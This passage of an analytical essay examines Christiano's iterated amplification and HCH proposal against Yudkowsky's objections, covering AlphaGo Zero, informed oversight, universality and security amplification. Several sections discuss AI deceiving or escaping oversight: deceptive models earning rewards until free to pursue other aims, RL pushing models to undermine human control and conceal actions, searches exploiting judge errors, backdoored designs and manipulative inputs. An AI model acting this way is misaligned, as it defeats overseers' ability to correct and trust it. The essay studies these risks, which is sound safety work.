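The dilemma leaves out the possibility that an assembly could understand something through its written notes and their many readers, even if no single reader understands all of it. Suppose, for example, that a note states that the slope of x² is 2x. An agent who knows only algebra can check it. Moving from x to x + h changes x² by 2xh + h², and dividing by h gives 2x + h, which gets as close to 2x as anyone likes as h shrinks. Another agent can check the rule for adding slopes. A third can then use both notes to find the slope of x² + 3x without repeating either check. None of them has learned calculus, but unlike the dog, each could follow the reason for their step.

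Christiano defended a similar position in the comments, arguing that knowledge people can formalize is easy to distribute, and that intuition mainly helps them reach quickly what formal work would reach slowly. This requires the assembly to divide the knowledge as well as the work. For example, two agents might each be responsible for a different constraint on a theory, while a third reasons about the theory that satisfies both.

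How well this works depends on how much a newcomer must read before contributing anything. In the same thread, a commenter who worried about people becoming "human transistors" was content with scientists who each think for a week. If it takes a day or two to absorb what others have found, most of the week is left for new work. The same commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could safely match a single scientist with a week, even though their combined time comes to more than 40,000 forty-hour weeks. If the notes take longer to absorb than each reader has, adding readers doesn't help. Another commenter thought that the most interesting scientific problems might pose the same difficulty even for people with a week, who would spend it all catching up and then vanish. Yudkowsky's agents have a day, and nobody in the thread could say whether that is enough.

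Even with enough time to read, an agent can check a step without knowing its purpose. It can confirm that the slope of x² is 2x, for example, without learning whether the result will be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Yudkowsky's objection is mostly about purpose. Christiano also recognized that people who only manipulate a theory formally may be unable to tell whether it just makes predictions or is itself an optimizer. He hoped that the assembly could break that question into small pieces too. The notes would then have to record the purpose of each piece of work, and someone at every level would have to be able to compare that record with what the piece actually does.

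Companies come close to meeting this requirement. A commenter named Eli said that they achieve results well beyond any employee's ability and are only moderately unaligned, because their executives have a fairly good idea of the whole. But executives have usually had years to learn the business, while the person at the top of the tree has only a day. Eli also said that small teams in a company have too little power to do much damage, which may explain companies' relatively good behaviour just as well as their executives' understanding does.

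The FAQ is less reassuring on this point. Zhu says that people who don't know calculus would struggle to work out how to build a rocket using a plain tree of questions, but might manage it as agents with a shared external memory. They would carry out "a higher-level cognitive system", much like ants in a colony. No ant understands the colony, so this is the first half of Yudkowsky's dilemma again unless the memory holds explanations that its readers can check. Zhu is unsure of the details, and the FAQ lists among the proposal's main open problems whether people can safely split up every task they care about without building an AGI out of human transistors.

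So the dilemma isn't conclusive, but the proposed way out leaves a large problem unsolved. Someone who already knows calculus can easily divide it into steps that a beginner can check. The agents in the test case have no such person to guide them, so they would have to discover which notes are worth writing, without relying on a blind search that keeps whatever seems to work. Some of what a mathematician contributes at that stage may also never have been put into words. Christiano accepted that an assembly can't use questions to extract a skill stored only in someone's brain, and would have to learn it from scratch.

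In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors. If they could, he was optimistic about good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether any had appeared, and he answered "I think not". He said his group was making reasonable progress on physics questions, which he considered easier than the original task but subject to basically the same problems. The work had gone much more slowly than he had hoped.

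## Christiano's case for capability without unaligned optimization

In his 2018 replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano described three steps: build weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them so that they become more capable without adding any, and repeat. His argument requires that nothing in the system, at any stage, selects hard for results its overseers don't want, so a critic has to say where such optimization enters. The objection about one-day agents assumes that an assembly is safe only if its members understand what it is doing, but Christiano's argument doesn't require the people in the tree to understand the whole.

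### The pressures Christiano worries about

Reinforcement learning trains a system to get as much reward as it can, but Christiano pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that it isn't clear where to find a reward that accurately reflects what people care about.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily test whether a program solves the cube and how many moves it takes, and they can train on that score. But a program could get the same perfect score while also using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem because, even when X is easy to test for, it is very hard to test whether a program is "optimized for X and nothing else".

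Christiano said that training on X selects only for X, but is liable to produce a system that itself optimizes for some Y and whose actions then serve both. If so, misalignment has a specific cause, the system's own optimization for Y, which developers can try to detect or avoid.

Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem, since it would have only the properties the person has, and this was why he kept finding Christiano's work exciting. Christiano agreed that exact imitation would avoid the problem, but he thought it implausible and wasn't relying on it. He expected his imitations to make many mistakes. He wanted an imperfect copy to be less competent than the original without aiming at anything different.

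### From IQ 199 to IQ 200

The 2017 Facebook thread contains the clearest statement of why Christiano thought this was possible. Yudkowsky began with what he called an oversimplified summary of the disagreement. He wrote that Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning performs more and more faithfully, and wants to compose such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky expected the learned black box to kill its users before they had completed one operation. He cited evolution as a precedent, because its search over genes produced humans with aims of their own. He argued that a learner that can predict complicated human judgments must be able to search over hypotheses as large as a human mind, and that one of those hypotheses may be an optimizer too.

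Christiano called this mostly correct and agreed that an arbitrarily large black box would kill the people who used it. But he wrote that before anyone tries to produce an "aligned AI with IQ 200", people can produce an "aligned AI with IQ 199". Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small adjustments to a network, so the network's intelligence almost has to rise continuously. He wanted alignment to be an "inductive invariant", a property that every system in the sequence passes on to the next, rather than something suddenly injected into a very powerful system.

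The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If A[0] is aligned, and each aligned A[n] leads to an aligned A[n+1], then every model in the sequence is aligned. A single copy of A[n] is a little less capable than the model in training, but the overseer is the whole composite, which should be more capable.

The inductive argument for alignment weakens with each round if every round carries some risk of failure. If each round has an independent 1% chance of losing alignment, the chance that alignment survives 50 rounds is 0.99^50, or about 60%. With a 0.1% risk per round, it is about 95%. Christiano hopes that alignment can also improve, since he thinks an agent close enough to being aligned may become more aligned as it thinks longer. Small errors could then shrink from round to round. This only helps an agent that is still trying to be aligned, because one with a hidden aim would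 use the extra thought to pursue it.

Buck, another participant in the thread, guessed that Yudkowsky would say an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful but is unlikely to be built, because even a dim aligned AI requires a learner powerful enough for dangerous optimizers to form inside it. He guessed Yudkowsky would add that a developer who trains each agent to imitate the last would probably lose to one who builds the IQ-200 system directly. Christiano answered that the first step needs only a subhuman AI similar in kind to those of 2017. He said that anyone who thought such systems couldn't be aligned, or couldn't take part in amplification, should be able to state that claim and have it tested. Buck doubted that the networks of the day could help much without attention, memory and hierarchical planning, and he expected those additions to make them dangerous.

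Progress since then has been gradual enough to support part of Christiano's answer. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. According to the same article, Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to iterate. Gradual progress also gives people a chance to correct only the mistakes they notice.

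### Why "think longer" matters most

In the thread, Christiano said the most important general type of amplification was "think longer." He thought splitting a question into pieces was a relatively easy case. In the more general version, an agent keeps a workspace of notes and updates it once with each call to the model, using as many calls as the problem needs.

An agent that thinks for longer doesn't need a goal from outside, because it applies the judgment it already has to more considerations. By contrast, Christiano wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. The likely reason, according to Ofer, a commenter on the post, is that such a search maximizes whatever function it receives, and strongly maximizing a slightly wrong function leads to bad outcomes.

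Raemon later reread the thread and could see only one counterargument, which was that developers would already need to know how to search for helpful plans before they could build a system that helps someone think longer about anything important. This is a strong objection because thinking largely consists of coming up with ideas and discarding the bad ones. Christiano must therefore be claiming that thinking does involve search, but that the search uses the thinker's own standards. His case then depends on whether those standards survive thousands of calls and several rounds of training.

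### Informed oversight and worst-case reliability

The distilled network might have aims that the composite lacks. Christiano said dealing with this would require two further tools.

Informed oversight means the overseer can tell when an agent has chosen an action to bring about an undesirable consequence. In the cube example, a person watching the program solve the puzzle would miss the phone signals. A more capable overseer might catch them, especially if it could see some of the agent's thinking. Christiano suggested sharing weights between the agent and a second model that generates explanations, so that the second model can use what the agent has learned to explain the agent's actions.

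Worst-case reliability concerns situations that the overseer hasn't seen. If one input in ten million triggers bad behaviour, a million random checks have less than a 10% chance of finding one, yet a widely used system might receive such an input every day. Researchers could search for these inputs and train against them, try to prove that there are none, or learn enough about the network's internals to see why it won't misbehave. In the comments under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, Wei Dai quoted Christiano's assessment that all of these approaches "feel very difficult", though Christiano saw no convincing deal-breakers.

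He had also considered training a very large ensemble of predictors, hoping at least one would be honest, and then checking reality wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that a million predictors would take a million times the resources. By 2018 Christiano had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons too, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would leave a project almost totally doomed. He said that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

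Even if both tools work, they might restrict training so much that the resulting AI can't compete. Ofer, a commenter, compared how long OpenAI would need to build an aligned general AI by amplification with how long it would need to build any general AI as fast as it could. He guessed there was a 5% chance that the aligned one would take no more than twice as long, and a 30% chance that it would take no more than ten times as long. He made the good point that a learner people must be able to trust has fewer options than one that can use whatever works. Christiano replied that he normally put the chance of things going fine without any coordination at about 50%.

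### AlphaGo Zero as a working model

Christiano's best evidence that a loop of this kind can produce great ability is AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its first moves are random too.

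Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Every simulation starts from the current board and follows a path through possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average of the network's estimates for positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network first gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. Once the search has tried the first move five times, its bonus is proportional to 0.6/6 = 0.1, while the bonus for the untried move is still proportional to 0.3. The search therefore tries high-probability moves early but can then turn to others. When a path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates Q for each move along the path. After the last simulation,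 the program is most likely to play the moves it has tried most often.

These visits give a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The game continues to the end, and the rules determine the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second falls as p gets closer to the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The next games use the improved network, so each round of amplification starts from a stronger player.

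Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, over 29 million games, and then compared it with other programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
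| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |

Each 200 points multiplies the odds of winning by about three, so the search's 2,130-point advantage over the bare network implies odds of more than 3^10, or 59,049, to one. Yet the bare network came close to AlphaGo Fan without searching ahead at all. Distillation had stored much of what the search found in the network, but after 40 days the network was still far weaker than the process it was trained to copy. If distillation had been complete, adding the search would not have improved its play.

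Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it after less than a day of training. Copying experts wasn't enough to match a network that could copy something better than itself. In Christiano's proposal, amplification provides the better system to copy.

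His description of the program contains a relevant mistake. He wrote that the amplification step uses tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins", a rollout being a quick game played to the end from the position under consideration. In *fig's shortform*, fig points out that AlphaGo Zero's search has no rollouts, though the earlier AlphaGo Fan used them. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on v, and training compares v with the actual result only after the game is finished.

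### Who decides whether the answers are improving?

Yudkowsky replied that amplification differs from AlphaGo Zero in how success is measured. He thought AlphaGo Zero stays aimed at winning because its process ends with a precise formal measure of success, namely who won the game, and that amplification has no such measure.

Yudkowsky gave a counterexample in which a recurrent neural network, one that feeds its own internal state back into itself, plays Go. Its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 passes, starts the first network from there, runs it for another 200 passes and trains on the result. If the network can't improve indefinitely just by running longer, this procedure eventually only reproduces whatever the network settles on, even though the original was playing to win.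 No outside score shows that the moves have stopped getting better. He concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the system being amplified could become very smart by itself in the limit.

Suppose 100 stands for the best answers a thinker could reach with unlimited time, and each round of the loop closes half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the score is 50, 75 and 87.5 after the first three rounds and 99.9 after ten. It approaches 100 quickly but never exceeds it.

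Christiano accepted the ceiling, writing that amplification works no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought human deliberation eventually converges on good enough answers. History isn't a clean test of that view, since scientists have always been able to find their mistakes through experiments. People in an amplified system could ask for experiments too, but the system would then again depend partly on an outside measure, and it might wait years for results on problems like the transit design.

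He conceded more to Charlie Steiner, who commented under the AlphaGo Zero post that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both players move at random, so the program always has some ground truth to learn from. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, noted that people tend to judge a Go program on a single scale that doesn't separate alignment from capability. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that repeated amplification and distillation can produce superhuman ability, but it gives little evidence about keeping a system aligned, particularly because its amplifier is the kind of search that Christiano wouldn't use to pursue a goal in the real world.

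### Doing without a pivotal act

MIRI's argument starts from the claim that a pivotal act needs a far-reaching plan whose parts fit together. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat. It could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these contributions would have to end the period of risk on its own.

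He also objected to the politics of many proposed acts, which require an AI laboratory to gain overwhelming power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and Christiano expected governments to recognize this and respond strongly. He considered ordinary policy change unlikely by historical standards, but gave it much higher odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival.

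Christiano expected early transformative systems to learn smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops and combine those abilities in large collaborations, rather than have one mind carry out a great technical project under a single plan. Many people would be involved at first, and fewer later on. The work would produce intermediate results for people to check, and he thought checking work was much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development.

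This weakens the first premise considerably. If many modest contributions are enough, no single system has to find the extremely rare plan that the rest of MIRI's argument depends on. But the conservation argument can still apply to the collaboration as a whole, and human managers can't provide the far-sightedness once machines have replaced them. In Christiano's picture, people have more time before that happens, and better AI research assistants to help them use that time.

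In the same post, Christiano conceded points that make his proposal harder. He agreed that training teaches an AI how its environment works more robustly than it teaches the AI to be nice. He also accepted that even an AI imitating a person who is trying to be nice would probably end up modelling the physical process that produced the examples instead of becoming nice itself. And he gave only roughly even odds that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when it mattered, though he added that his central hopes didn't depend on it.

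### Planners and supervisors

By this time Christiano was also defending systems trained on rewards, as long as the reward improved along with the system. He said in the 2022 post that people wouldn't be happy with any physically implemented reward function if an arbitrarily smart AI optimized it as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". The inductive argument holds in this version only if the overseers keep up with the model.

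In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, he explained how they might do so. A planning AI proposes actions, and people evaluate a random sample of them with help from a supervising AI. If the evaluation is good enough, every action that the planner knows people would reject on reflection gets a low reward.

Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge plans reaching only one day ahead. The planner acquires a new ability and starts to plan years ahead, the supervisor approves a disastrous plan, and people carry it out. Christiano asked how the planner had acquired the ability and why the same mechanism wouldn't also help the supervisor. In his design, both are parts of the same model and receive the same data. If the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor gets the result too. Training also develops the model's internals for both jobs.

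That is a good answer to the claim that planners naturally surpass their supervisors, but it doesn't show that supervisors will keep up. A model might use knowledge to make plans but fail to use it when answering questions about them, and Christiano said his research focused on such cases. He also raised the possibility that a deceptive model could earn high rewards only until it had a chance to pursue something else.

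Alfour also worried that a well-behaved model could, through its notes, its tools or other models, become part of a larger system that isn't well-behaved. Christiano thought this was part of the existing problem of evaluating plans, which already includes evaluating how they would affect the alignment of later systems. But he agreed in principle that a model with something as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that the model alone cannot. He accepted that such a system could deliberately disempower everyone even though the model inside it had no representation of that fact. This is a large concession to the Chinese Room objection, because it means the overseers have to judge what the whole system would bring about, even if nothing looks wrong inside the model.

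### A shorter time for each step

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" and a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. He thought AI could completely take over AI research within several months to several years. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that Christiano believed six months of such research could then produce more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

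Fast progress can still come in small steps. But if developers took 100 steps in six months, they would have less than two days to check each model before training the next. They would also understand less of what they were checking. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI.

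The induction needs less capable models to supervise more capable ones. Christiano said at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that nobody had yet shown they can do so effectively, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026). He still blames particular pressures more than capability itself. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* (2026) reports his concern that reinforcement learning, by encouraging models to maximize rewards, could motivate them to undermine human control and conceal what they are doing.

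In the same month, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarized Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. This would require AIs that people can trust to do alignment research before alignment has been solved.

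## How a search can be split into small steps, and where it fails

An assembly can carry out a search that none of its members carries out, as a few lines of pseudocode can show. Suppose an assembly has to choose the parts for an automatic weather station that will run unattended through a polar winter. The station has 20 parts, and each part comes in 8 models.

```
goal = STATE("What must the station do?")
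for each of the 20 parts:
    options = PROPOSE(part)                       # 8 models
    for each option in options:
        result = PREDICT(option, "polar winter")
        score[option] = JUDGE(goal, result)
    choice[part] = COMBINE(score)                 # highest of 8 scores
return all 20 choices
```

Each word in capitals is a call to a different person, or to a model trained to answer as that person would. Whoever answers sees only what is in the brackets. STATE writes "send a temperature reading every hour until April". PROPOSE receives the word "battery" and lists eight batteries. PREDICT receives the name of one battery and replies that it keeps 60% of its charge at −40 °C. JUDGE compares that reply with the goal and gives it 7 out of 10. COMBINE receives eight numbers labelled A to H and returns the label of the largest.

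The loop as a whole searches for a weather station, though no one person in it does. The person doing COMBINE comes closest, but has never heard of the battery and would do the same job for a cake recipe. The loop also fits the formula for consequentialist reasoning, which picks the action a with the highest value of u(f(a)). PREDICT supplies f and JUDGE supplies u. TekhneMakre had asked how far-sightedness gets into an assembly of short-sighted people. Here it comes from the first message, which mentions April, and from PREDICT, which looks ahead to the winter.

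Longer chains of cause and effect can be split up in the same way. The article *Consequentialist cognition* on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes planning that starts from a desired outcome. The planner works out which events would probably bring it about, then what would probably bring about those events, until the chain reaches an action. For example, readings in April require power in April, which requires a turbine that hasn't iced up, which requires a heater on its shaft. A different person can work out each step.

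Christiano has pointed out that MIRI's research also needs a way to break cognitive work into steps. MIRI traditionally aimed to describe the steps explicitly enough for a computer to run them, such as one logical deduction or one step of reasoning back from a goal. Amplification needs steps that a person can perform, which he thought was easier because people can do much more than transistors. He granted MIRI's approach one advantage, that working out every step in advance gives better grounds for believing that the steps preserve alignment. A critic in the same discussion doubted that the two problems were so similar, arguing that a design for an agent with well-defined values wouldn't tell short-lived people who can't state their own values how to divide up their work.

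### Where the criterion is

Anyone can see what the weather-station search selects for by reading the goal and looking through the scores. Changing the goal is just as easy. Adding "and leave nothing toxic in the ice" takes one sentence, and asking JUDGE about that separately only doubles the number of judgments.

With outcome-based training, developers would instead simulate many winters, reward a network whenever its station was still transmitting in April, and adjust the weights after each run. They can read the reward they wrote, but the network's criteria for judging parts are implicit in its weights and may not match what the developers meant. If every simulated winter was dry, a network that selects parts for surviving winters in general earns the same reward as one that selects them for surviving dry winters. To add the condition about toxic materials, the developers would have to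 change the reward and train the network again, and they still couldn't tell from its weights whether it had learned the condition.

A readable criterion may still be incomplete, because a judge may not write down why an option scored 7 and not 4. A larger gap is that no one scores the options that PROPOSE leaves out. Suppose 80 suitable batteries are on sale and PROPOSE lists eight of them. Narrowing 80 to 8 is a tenfold selection, or about 3.3 bits, while JUDGE's choice of one from eight adds only 3. If the same is true of all 20 parts, the proposals contribute about 66 bits and the judgments 60, so more than half of the selection happens without any message recording a criterion. This matters a good deal if PROPOSE is a trained model with some criterion of its own. Distillation later discards even the readable messages.

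### Choices that people can judge one at a time

There are 8^20 = 2^60 possible stations. If the parts don't affect one another, 160 judgments are enough to find the best one, as with the lock whose dials click, because a station's score is then a sum,

S = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₂₀(x₂₀),

and the largest sum is made up of the largest value of each term. At ten minutes per judgment, this takes less than 27 hours. Judging every complete station would take about 22 trillion years.

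The parts of a real station affect one another. Suppose they fall into independent groups, and a judge has to see a whole group to score it. If each group has k parts, there are 20/k groups and 8^k ways to fill each one.

| Parts in each group | Judgments |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 |
| 2 | 640 |
| 4 | 20,480 |
| 5 | 131,072 |
| 10 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 20 | 1,152,921,504,606,846,976 |

A tree of 1,111,111 people could make about 53 million ten-minute judgments in an eight-hour day. It could easily handle groups of five, but groups of ten would need about 40 times as many people.

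The pattern of interactions matters as well as their number. If each part affects only the next one on the list, every part is still indirectly linked to every other, but the assembly needs scores only for the 64 combinations of models in each neighbouring pair. With 19 pairs, that makes 1,216 judgments. Each person along the list records the best total so far for each of the eight models of the current part, and the next person needs only those eight numbers.

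Engineers often create favourable patterns on purpose. If all 20 parts have to run on the same voltage, someone who sees only one part has no reason to prefer one voltage over another. Twenty people choosing at random among eight voltages would all agree about once in 10^17 attempts, but a single message at the start telling everyone to use 12 volts solves the problem. Somebody has to know to settle the voltage first, though, and for a task as new as Hessian-free optimization once was, there may be nobody who knows which choice to settle first.

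Local judgments can be right about everything they cover and still fail to predict the distant result. Suppose the best battery gives off a little heat. It is light, it holds its charge, and all its scores are accurate, but over the winter its heat melts some snow, the water refreezes on the antenna, and the station stops transmitting in February. Someone has to ask about the battery and the antenna together to catch this. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four that could cause such a problem, and asking about every group is impractical once there are thousands of parts.

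MIRI assumes that the parts of a plan for a pivotal act must fit together, which amounts to claiming that such plans are tightly coupled. We can use the arithmetic to work out what would follow if they are, but not to determine whether they are. Most large human projects have been coupled in some places and separable in others, which is a reason to doubt any general answer.

Even when the parts are independent, small errors add up across them, as they do across rounds of training. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a single failure spoils the whole, a combination of ten of its decisions goes wrong 9.6% of the time, and a combination of 20 about 18% of the time. Christiano calls reducing such failures reliability amplification, and a simple form of it is a majority vote among three judges. If each judge errs 1% of the time and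 their errors are independent, a vote goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time and a set of 20 votes about 0.6% of the time. The 20 votes require 60 judgments.

### How a larger search selects the judge's mistakes

Errors do more damage when plans are tightly coupled, because the assembly then has to generate many complete plans and judge each one as a whole. In the genetic-algorithm example, one plan in a billion is good, and one in a million is bad but fools the judge. Among a billion plans, the judge would therefore accept about 1,000 bad ones for every good one.

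A larger search makes the problem worse because it usually returns the highest-scoring plan, and very high scores tend to have different causes from moderately high ones. In the following invented example, a plan can score above average either because it is a better plan or because it exploits a mistake in the judge's reasoning.

| Points above average | Plans that deserve it | Plans that exploit a mistake | Undeserved per deserved |
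|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A search through a few thousand plans will probably find a modest but real improvement. If the search covers millions of plans, it will probably pick one that benefits from an error in the scoring, and the people running it will still see the score go up.

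The example assumes that great merit becomes rare faster than great mistakes by the judge. If the reverse were true, more search would help. The assumption seems reasonable for hard tasks, since a good plan has to get many things right together, while a plan that fools a judge may need to exploit only one weakness. Formal proofs are again an exception, because a program that checks every line leaves almost nothing to exploit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) starts from a related idea in complexity theory, that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

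Where no such check exists, judgment has to improve along with the search. To reach even odds in the 1,000-to-1 case, the judge would have to be fooled by only one bad plan in a billion, rather than one in a million. Searching for a one-in-a-trillion plan would require another thousandfold improvement.

An assembly has an advantage here because it can put far more work into judging a plan than into generating it. If a second judge makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, only one plan in a trillion is bad and passes both, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a plan passing both is good. But if half of the bad plans that pass the first judge also pass the second, the odds are still 500 to 1 that such a plan is bad. Copies of a single model would probably be much closer to the second case.

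The same reasoning applies if developers reward a model for earning the judge's approval, because training is then the large search.

### Universality

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano listed the need to better understand which forms of optimization cause trouble as one of the difficulties facing his approach. He returned to the problem in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) and companion posts, one of which covers consequentialist reasoning arising inside HCH.

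Such reasoning can arise without anyone asking for it. Christiano expects that ideas in a large enough group of people would undergo selection, and that this could produce systems one could describe as having beliefs. Imagine a piece of advice that ends with "include this in the questions you pass down". If each reader puts it into two of their ten questions, one copy at the top becomes 64 copies at the sixth level below. Advice that readers pass on only half the time dies out. Advice spreads if people copy it, whether or not it is true or helpful. In a very large tree many versions compete, so one that spreads well can emerge without an outside attacker designing it.

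Christiano's proposed remedy is universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything that any sufficiently simple computation knows. He considers a computation, C, that searches through simple programs for one that labels photographs well, then runs that program on a new photograph. The program may respond to a curve in the new photograph that is common in pictures of dogs. Christiano would then say, loosely, that C "believes" the photograph contains such a curve. A universal overseer must know this too, along with anything else the program's success implies about the photograph. The overseer gets slightly more resources than C, because some more complicated computation could always outdo an overseer of fixed size.

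Computations shouldn't be able to trick an overseer with this property. Christiano gave the example of a computation C that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If C's design relies on the backdoor working, the overseer also knows about the backdoor and can reject the design.

The formal definition compares expectations. Let E be the expectations of an outside observer, E₁ those of the overseer, and E₂ the beliefs that someone might reasonably ascribe to C. The overseer dominates C if

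E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about E₁ and E₂. Let X be 1 if a computer has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The observer learns that the overseer puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%, while C's behaviour implies 90%. If the overseer dominates C, the observer still expects 2%, because C has no relevant knowledge that the overseer lacks. An overseer is universal if it dominates every C in this way, given resources to match.

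Blind search is a difficult case for this definition because it can find a plan that fools the judge even though nothing in the search represents how the plan does so. *Towards formalizing universality* acknowledges that selecting among many computations may turn up one that tricks the overseer. Christiano proposes applying universality to the whole process, including the selection. In the 1,000-to-1 example, an overseer that understood the whole process would know that plans the judge accepts are nearly always bad, so it would reject them. That would be safe but wouldn't help anyone pick out the good plan.

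Christiano also proposed a filter for HCH. A second process examines the transcript of HCH's work, identifies what information would best show whether something is wrong, and then uses that information to check. The filter is useful only if it has at least as much knowledge as whatever arose in the transcript, so it must also be universal.

It isn't clear that HCH, or any other system, has the property. Suppose C predicts events in a room with two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. C could then count as having detailed beliefs about both of them. To work out what Alice is thinking, the overseer would have to find a rule that connects the positions of atoms with thoughts. Christiano hoped that finding this rule wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation was. He was fairly optimistic about computations that design new ways of reasoning, since the overseer can follow the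 reasons for the design. He worried much more about opaque computations that simply work.

Christiano says the biggest source of informality in his definition of universality is that it doesn't specify exactly which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. Universality also depends on the observer, because an overseer has to know every fact that the observer knows. A debate that Christiano judges might be universal from his point of view, but a debate that Alice judges isn't, unless he thinks she knows everything he does. Because universality concerns what the observer expects, a computation that makes a lucky guess can still trick a universal overseer. Christiano considers this acceptable. He argues that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for expecting it has addressed the problem. He presented the definition as preliminary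 and thought that none of the practical systems he described would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism.

### Splitting the input as well as the work

Some messages might manipulate whoever reads them. Christiano's answer is meta-execution, in which nobody sees the whole input or follows all of the reasoning. If someone sends the assembly a 40-page letter, one person might learn only that it has 40 pages and ask another what the first page is about. That person sees only a few short descriptions of paragraphs, and so on down to people who read a phrase or two. Many people work in parallel, each keeping track of a small part of the reasoning.

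The hope is that this makes the assembly harder to manipulate than its members, which Christiano calls security amplification. *Universality and security amplification* sets out the argument. Suppose that the simplest message able to corrupt one person has complexity k. If the group divides every more complex input into pieces simpler than k, then no piece can corrupt its reader, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than k. A group of such groups would be safer still, and after enough rounds no feasible input would work as an attack. For this to succeed, someone would have to:

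- define a procedure for splitting inputs;
- find a suitable measure of complexity;
- show that everything above some base level splits into strictly simpler pieces;
- show that everything below that level is safe;
- show that the group stays corrigible, meaning open to correction, as long as its members do.

Yudkowsky's Chinese Room objection applies to the last requirement, because an input could spell out a program whose steps are each harmless to read. In a similar attack on computers, called return-oriented programming, attackers who can't add code to a program can sometimes take control of it by running fragments of its existing code in a new order. Christiano himself suspects that security would need additional measures, because a team may behave badly on some unusual inputs even if each member sees only ordinary ones.

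Shorter messages are easier to secure. If people may read only three words at a time from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are a billion possible messages, few enough for developers to try every one on a model of the reader. But people have some know-how that they can use only when they see something larger, such as a page of argument or a photograph. *Towards formalizing universality* notes that limiting a person's inputs removes some of this know-how, so the system is no longer universal from the point of view of someone who has it. Christiano hoped that an impoverished point of view might still be good enough for safety, but he admitted that this comes close to begging the question.

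### The comparison with PSPACE

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives some support to the idea that small steps can achieve a great deal. Suppose every person in HCH works in polynomial time, meaning that their working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A deep enough tree of these people can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

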